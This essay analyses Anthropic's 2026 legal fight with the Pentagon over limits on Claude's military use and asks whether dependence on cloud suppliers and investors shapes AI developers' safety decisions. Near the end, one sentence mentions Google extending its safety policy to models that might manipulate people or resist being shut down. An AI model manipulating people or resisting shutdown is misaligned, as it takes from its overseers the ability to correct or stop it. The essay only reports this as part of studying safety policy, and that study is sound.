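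Hegseth had no legal power to give that order, as the government's lawyers later conceded. After receiving the formal letter, Anthropic said the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers likewise told the California court that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

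But customers had reacted well before the lawyers explained this. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. The court noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the order without any legal process, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. A contractor that couldn't tell how far the order reached had good reason to drop Claude altogether, so the government could hurt Anthropic through other companies complying in advance.

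### What Anthropic's backers did

Microsoft, Google and Amazon did not join Anthropic's refusal, but they said in early March that they would keep offering Claude to customers for work outside defence. This followed the narrow reading of the designation and protected their own sales. Microsoft also filed a brief in California supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary halt to the designation. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which had also invested in Anthropic, said he hoped Anthropic and the Pentagon would work it out but that it would not be the end of the world if they didn't.

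Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court in Washington, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The docket lists no brief from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia in its own name. A trade association lets a company oppose the government without standing out, which is useful if the company has large military contracts.

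Anthropic also faced some pressure to settle. Reuters reported in early March that some investors were urging it to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed the matter with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic told the court that investors had raised concerns with it. None of this shows that a backer threatened to withdraw money or computing capacity, or asked Anthropic to give up either limit, though private conversations could have gone further. We also can't tell what the cloud providers would have done if a court had upheld Hegseth's order in full, because an injunction suspended it within four weeks.

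### What rivals accepted

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that these suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's and would never hold a veto over the department. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified systems a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban, and other developers also quickly offered models for defence and classified work, as Mondaq describes.

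OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's concerns. It published extracts from its contract, which barred the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and with cleared staff involved. After criticism, it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

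In a memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater". The weapons clause is weak mainly because it depends on the department's own policy, which the department can change. The surveillance clause seems closer to what Anthropic had wanted, though much depends on what counts as intentional. If the Pentagon was willing to give OpenAI this much, it and Anthropic may have been fairly close to agreement. Michael seems to have thought so. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

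Some employees of Anthropic's rivals sided with it. Fortune reports that more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits on the military use of its Gemini models. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to do the same because the danger to Anthropic was mainly financial and the country was in an active military conflict (MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*).

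The final rulings also differed. On 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the wording of the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, led to a different result.

| | California | Washington |
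|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk, under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, given the need to act quickly |
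| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chain lawful |

In Lin's view, a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but stopped defending this claim once Anthropic explained that it had no access to the models. The government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence for this, and noted that Michael had written the only risk assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

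The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant no harm but held that its intent didn't matter under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to do certain things. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

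The courts also seem to have understood Claude differently from each other. Lin treated the two limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them on the Pentagon's systems. Katsas thought Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. Both may be partly right, because training can lead a model to refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic deciding that it should.

The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the laws doesn't explain why. Katsas argued that speech could not have provoked the Pentagon, because it had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years. But it had also tolerated the two limits since 2024. Amodei's refusal was a public statement as well as a rejection of the Pentagon's terms, and the government acted a day later, so the timing fits either motive. The scope of the measures is better evidence. Removing Claude from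 military systems is a natural response to a supplier that refuses a term, but forbidding contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work looks much more like punishment. The appeals court reviewed only the narrower measure, so each court may have been right about the actions it reviewed.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had given the Pentagon too much power over its suppliers. A contractor that wants to keep a lawful restriction must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. On the majority's reading, the government could call that ability a supply chain risk. Other developers that sell to the Pentagon therefore have more to lose by refusing a term than they did before Anthropic's case.

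### Anthropic's dependence after the rulings

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The company argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending then.

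The Pentagon can meanwhile keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling removes the wider bans. According to Steptoe, by 19 October the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. Some contractors may stop using Claude in all their work anyway, because many use the same staff and software for military and other projects.

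The Pentagon now has less financial leverage over Anthropic than it had in February, because it has already withdrawn its own business and the courts have blocked its attempt to take away the company's other customers. Anthropic's reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the Pentagon excluded it. The government has also found another reason to want Anthropic's help. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

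However, Anthropic depends on the government much more for permission to sell its models than for revenue. Losing the Pentagon agreement cost it well under 1 per cent of its revenue, but in June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's prospectus lists both the restrictions and the Pentagon's ban among the government actions that could harm its business, though Mint's account of the prospectus doesn't connect the two.

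## Whether dependence shapes safety decisions without any demand

The Pentagon told Anthropic exactly what it wanted, but nobody has shown that a cloud company or investor ever told a developer to drop a safety decision. A developer could still drop one unprompted if it guesses that its patrons would like it to, just as the charity closed its rural clinics before the foundation had asked.

The argument that this happens has four steps:

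1. Developers can't quickly replace the companies that supply their computing capacity and money.
2. Some safety decisions go against those companies' interests.
3. Developers know what those interests are, from contracts, from raising money or by guessing.
4. Developers therefore make different safety decisions from the ones they would make without the dependence.

The last step isn't automatic, because a developer can know what its patron wants and ignore it. The step also covers two effects. A developer may avoid a decision because it expects the patron to disapprove (anticipatory compliance), or because it owes the patron a fixed sum every month and finds the decision too expensive. The payment has this effect even if nobody at the patron has an opinion about the decision.

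### Replacing compute and capital

OpenAI was slow to change cloud providers even when it was much smaller, and developers have since tied themselves more closely to their suppliers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $54.6 billion in computing commitments it couldn't cancel at the end of 2025. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the company's total contractual obligations had reached $895.4 billion by November 2026. The two figures count somewhat different things, but that can't explain most of the increase.

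In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei explained why he wasn't buying even more capacity. He said a developer that bought enough for $1 trillion in revenue and then earned $800 billion would go bankrupt.

Anthropic runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so losing one supplier wouldn't stop it, but it would have little spare capacity to replace what it lost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as saying "customer demand exceeds available compute".

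The claim is much weaker for dependence on investors' money. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in June 2026, before its $81 billion share offering, so no single investor could leave it short of money by withholding funds. It was more exposed in mid-2025, when it was valued at $61 billion and wasn't yet profitable, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

### Which safety decisions patrons would oppose

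A cloud company that owns part of a developer would probably welcome some safety decisions and dislike others. This is a guess based on what each decision would cost the company.

| Safety decision | Likely view of a cloud company with a stake |
|---|---|
| Testing a model for embarrassing failures | In favour |
| Protecting model weights from theft | In favour |
| Cutting off customers who break the rules | Mixed |
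| Withholding a finished model | Usually against |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying its developer. Theft would therefore hurt the developer's shareholders as well as the public.

Whether dependence affects decisions to cut off customers is harder to judge. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion in revenue from the first nine months. A Reuters analysis suggests that cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar they made selling Claude in 2025, so they would lose fees if Anthropic removed these customers. But some of the violators are probably rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers,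 and Amazon and Google, as shareholders, have reason to want them removed.

Conflict is most likely over a finished model that would sell. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up. Investors who accept that offer presumably want the models released.

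### Patrons that ask for more safety

Some patrons have pushed developers towards caution, but their money gives them less influence once a richer patron arrives. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from some influence on OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Two years later Microsoft invested more than 30 times as much in OpenAI.

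Microsoft has also been the cautious party. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts, some praising Hitler, while Microsoft was preparing to sell xAI's newest model, Grok 4, through its cloud. The Verge reported that Microsoft's own tests of the model went badly and that the company at first let only selected customers try it. In September Microsoft offered Grok 4 more widely, with its own content filters on by default. Microsoft decided how the model reached its customers, though it didn't stop xAI from selling the model elsewhere.

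Business customers have asked specifically for security. In April 2025 the head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, published an open letter that urged software suppliers to put security ahead of rushing out new features and warned that AI agents were spreading the risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei made the broader claim to Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, qualities he also thinks are necessary to avoid disaster.

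The view is convenient for someone who sells such models, but it is probably right about many customers. A bank doesn't want an agent that deletes its records. But customers have much less reason to pay for safety that protects strangers than for safety that protects them. If Anthropic withheld a model because criminals could use it to attack hospitals, a bank might still want it.

### The Gulf investment memo

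Developers learn some of their patrons' interests from contract terms, such as those requiring them to launch on a partner's cloud as early as anywhere else. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that relying on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and affect its access to computing capacity, Reuters reports. The prospectus's warnings, including this one, are weak evidence of what managers think when deciding whether to release a model.

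A message that Amodei wrote to his staff in July 2025, obtained by WIRED, is more revealing. WIRED reported that Anthropic planned to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei had often warned against letting authoritarian governments gain power through AI, and a year earlier Anthropic had reportedly ruled out taking Saudi money. He conceded that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without this money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

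Amodei wanted investors who would get a financial return and nothing else, but he thought the prospect of their investing again could give them "some soft power" and make later requests harder to refuse. He planned to accept whatever money Anthropic could get without conditions, and to hold firm if the investors asked for more.

This is direct evidence that a developer's chief executive anticipated pressure before anyone applied it. It also shows that the need for capital changed a decision, since Anthropic took money from investors it had reasons to avoid. The Qatar Investment Authority joined its funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead another in February 2026. But the decision was about whose money to accept, not about testing or withholding a model, and neither investor is known to have asked for any change to a safety decision. Anthropic's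 cash has since made the promise of another round less valuable to it.

### What a two-month delay costs

Suppose a developer has set aside computing capacity costing $1 billion a month to train its next model, then delays the training by two months to make the model safer. If it pays only for what it uses, it pays nothing for this capacity during the delay. Under a take-or-pay commitment, it owes $2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, so the delay wastes whatever capacity the developer can't use for something else.

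The developer can use some of the capacity for other work, such as serving customers, and may be able to resell some. Let F be the monthly payment and m the length of the delay in months. If it reuses a share r at full value and resells a share s at a fraction q of what it paid, the waste is

F × m × (1 − r − s × q)

In the table, the developer resells a fifth of the capacity at half price. It reuses 70 per cent in the middle column and 10 per cent in the last. The delay also costs it $3 billion in profit, because a rival will overtake the new model on the same date whether or not the developer delays it. All the numbers are illustrative, and the table is in billions of dollars.

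| | Pays only for use | Take-or-pay, mostly reusable | Take-or-pay, mostly not reusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed during the delay | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Value of reused capacity | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Recovered by reselling | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wasted | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Lost profit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total cost of the delay | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

If the developer thinks the extra safety is worth $4 billion, it delays in the first two columns and goes ahead with training in the last. If it thinks the safety is worth $6 billion, it delays regardless of its contract. The commitment therefore changes only decisions that were already close. Most of the cost in every column comes from the rival.

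Anthropic is probably closest to the middle column, and may be better off than that. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. If it is turning customers away for lack of chips, delaying a training run could free capacity that brings in more than it costs.

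That could change as more capacity arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, while Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter. If sales don't catch up, idle capacity will be much harder to fill. Reselling it may not help, since contracts can forbid it and other developers might have too much capacity at the same time.

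A delay is also harder for a developer with little cash, because it has to pay the bill before it earns anything from the delayed model. This is a minor problem for Anthropic at present, since two months of the full SpaceX bill, about $6.2 billion, is less than 5 per cent of what it held in June.

### The delay Anthropic announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't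 satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

Investors probably already knew about the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures might slow the company against competitors. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares. The share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy shares that day, so we can't tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

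The announcement shows that Anthropic could postpone a major training run while owing its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. But it isn't evidence of autonomy from those suppliers by the test used for the four charities, because Amazon and Google aren't known to have objected. As shareholders, they would also suffer if someone stole the weights.

Outsiders also can't check how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date and Anthropic released its new products on schedule.

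Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

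In the same group's model, a rule that Anthropic announced alongside the delay matters more. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If it kept to this throughout a period of very rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so it may not last through such a period.

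Lifland's estimate and Amodei's description are compatible, because a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. Neither shows whether Anthropic would have waited longer if it had owed its suppliers less. To find out, we would need to know which longer delays it considered and why it rejected them.

Anthropic gave up more in its earlier handling of Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic could have sold the model, so the cloud companies lost possible fees. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that got early access for defensive security work, so they had less reason to complain. Anthropic has not yet had to show that it would withhold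 a profitable model for a year if a supplier objected, or if it were short of money.

### Why developers rewrote their safety policies

The largest developers publish policies on what precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Several have made their promises depend on what rivals do.

| Date | Developer | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | May follow its own policy only if others adopt similar ones | One developer's precautions do little if others take none |
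| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The rival would already have changed the level of risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards in place | Stopping alone would not help while rivals continued |

OpenAI added the conditions that it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that relaxing its requirements didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's new policy promised regular public reports on risk, and still provided for a delay if the company believed that it was leading the race and that the danger of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. TIME published this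 on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but the Pentagon was objecting to a separate matter, the limits on how it could use Claude.

None of the three companies gave pressure from a supplier or investor as a reason, but they would have little incentive to admit it, so this doesn't show there was none. Google's case is more informative because the company designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud and funds its research from advertising profits. It still made its promises conditional a year before Anthropic dropped its own, so competition can evidently produce this kind of change without a patron.

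Developers also revise policies because the first versions were rough. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared the policies to early versions of a product, which a company tries out and improves as it finds problems. He advised critics to look at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions. Some revisions add precautions. In September 2025, for example, Google extended its policy to cover models that might manipulate people or resist being shut down. But learning from experience doesn't explain why a promise should depend on what a rival does. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had a stake in how people judged such revisions.

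### Competition, founders and staff

Competition would push developers to release models quickly even if they owned all their chips. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Amodei wants developers to slow down together for the same reason. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that coordination would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

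Dependence and competition are hard to separate because each increases the other. Anthropic wanted Gulf money to keep up with rivals, and it signs long chip contracts because rivals would otherwise get the chips. Once it has signed, falling behind becomes more dangerous because it needs sales to cover the payments.

Founders have their own reasons for moving fast. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he argues that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. He also fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Because the founders control most shareholder votes, these beliefs would affect Anthropic's decisions even if Amazon and Google had never invested. So would their concern about safety, which Albergotti (2025) judged sincere in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. The newsletter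 writer thezvi is more mixed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

Staff can push safety decisions in either direction. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back. By Emerson's definition, a developer depends on its researchers as well as its suppliers, because researchers are hard to replace and rivals want them. Amodei uses this dependence deliberately. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

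If dependence were the main influence on safety decisions, a developer should become less cautious as its commitments grow. Anthropic's commitments grew enormously in 2026, and that year it dropped its promise about training but held back Mythos. Its models also became more dangerous and its cash reserves much larger, so dependence may still have had a smaller effect. But the Mythos decision suggests that a developer with large commitments can still be cautious.

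Outside evaluators might eventually find better evidence. Anthropic has begun giving some of them access to its internal work, although thezvi complains that this is less than the employee-like access Amodei promised. Evaluators could ask to see proposed delays that managers rejected, and check whether anyone mentioned what Google or Amazon would think.
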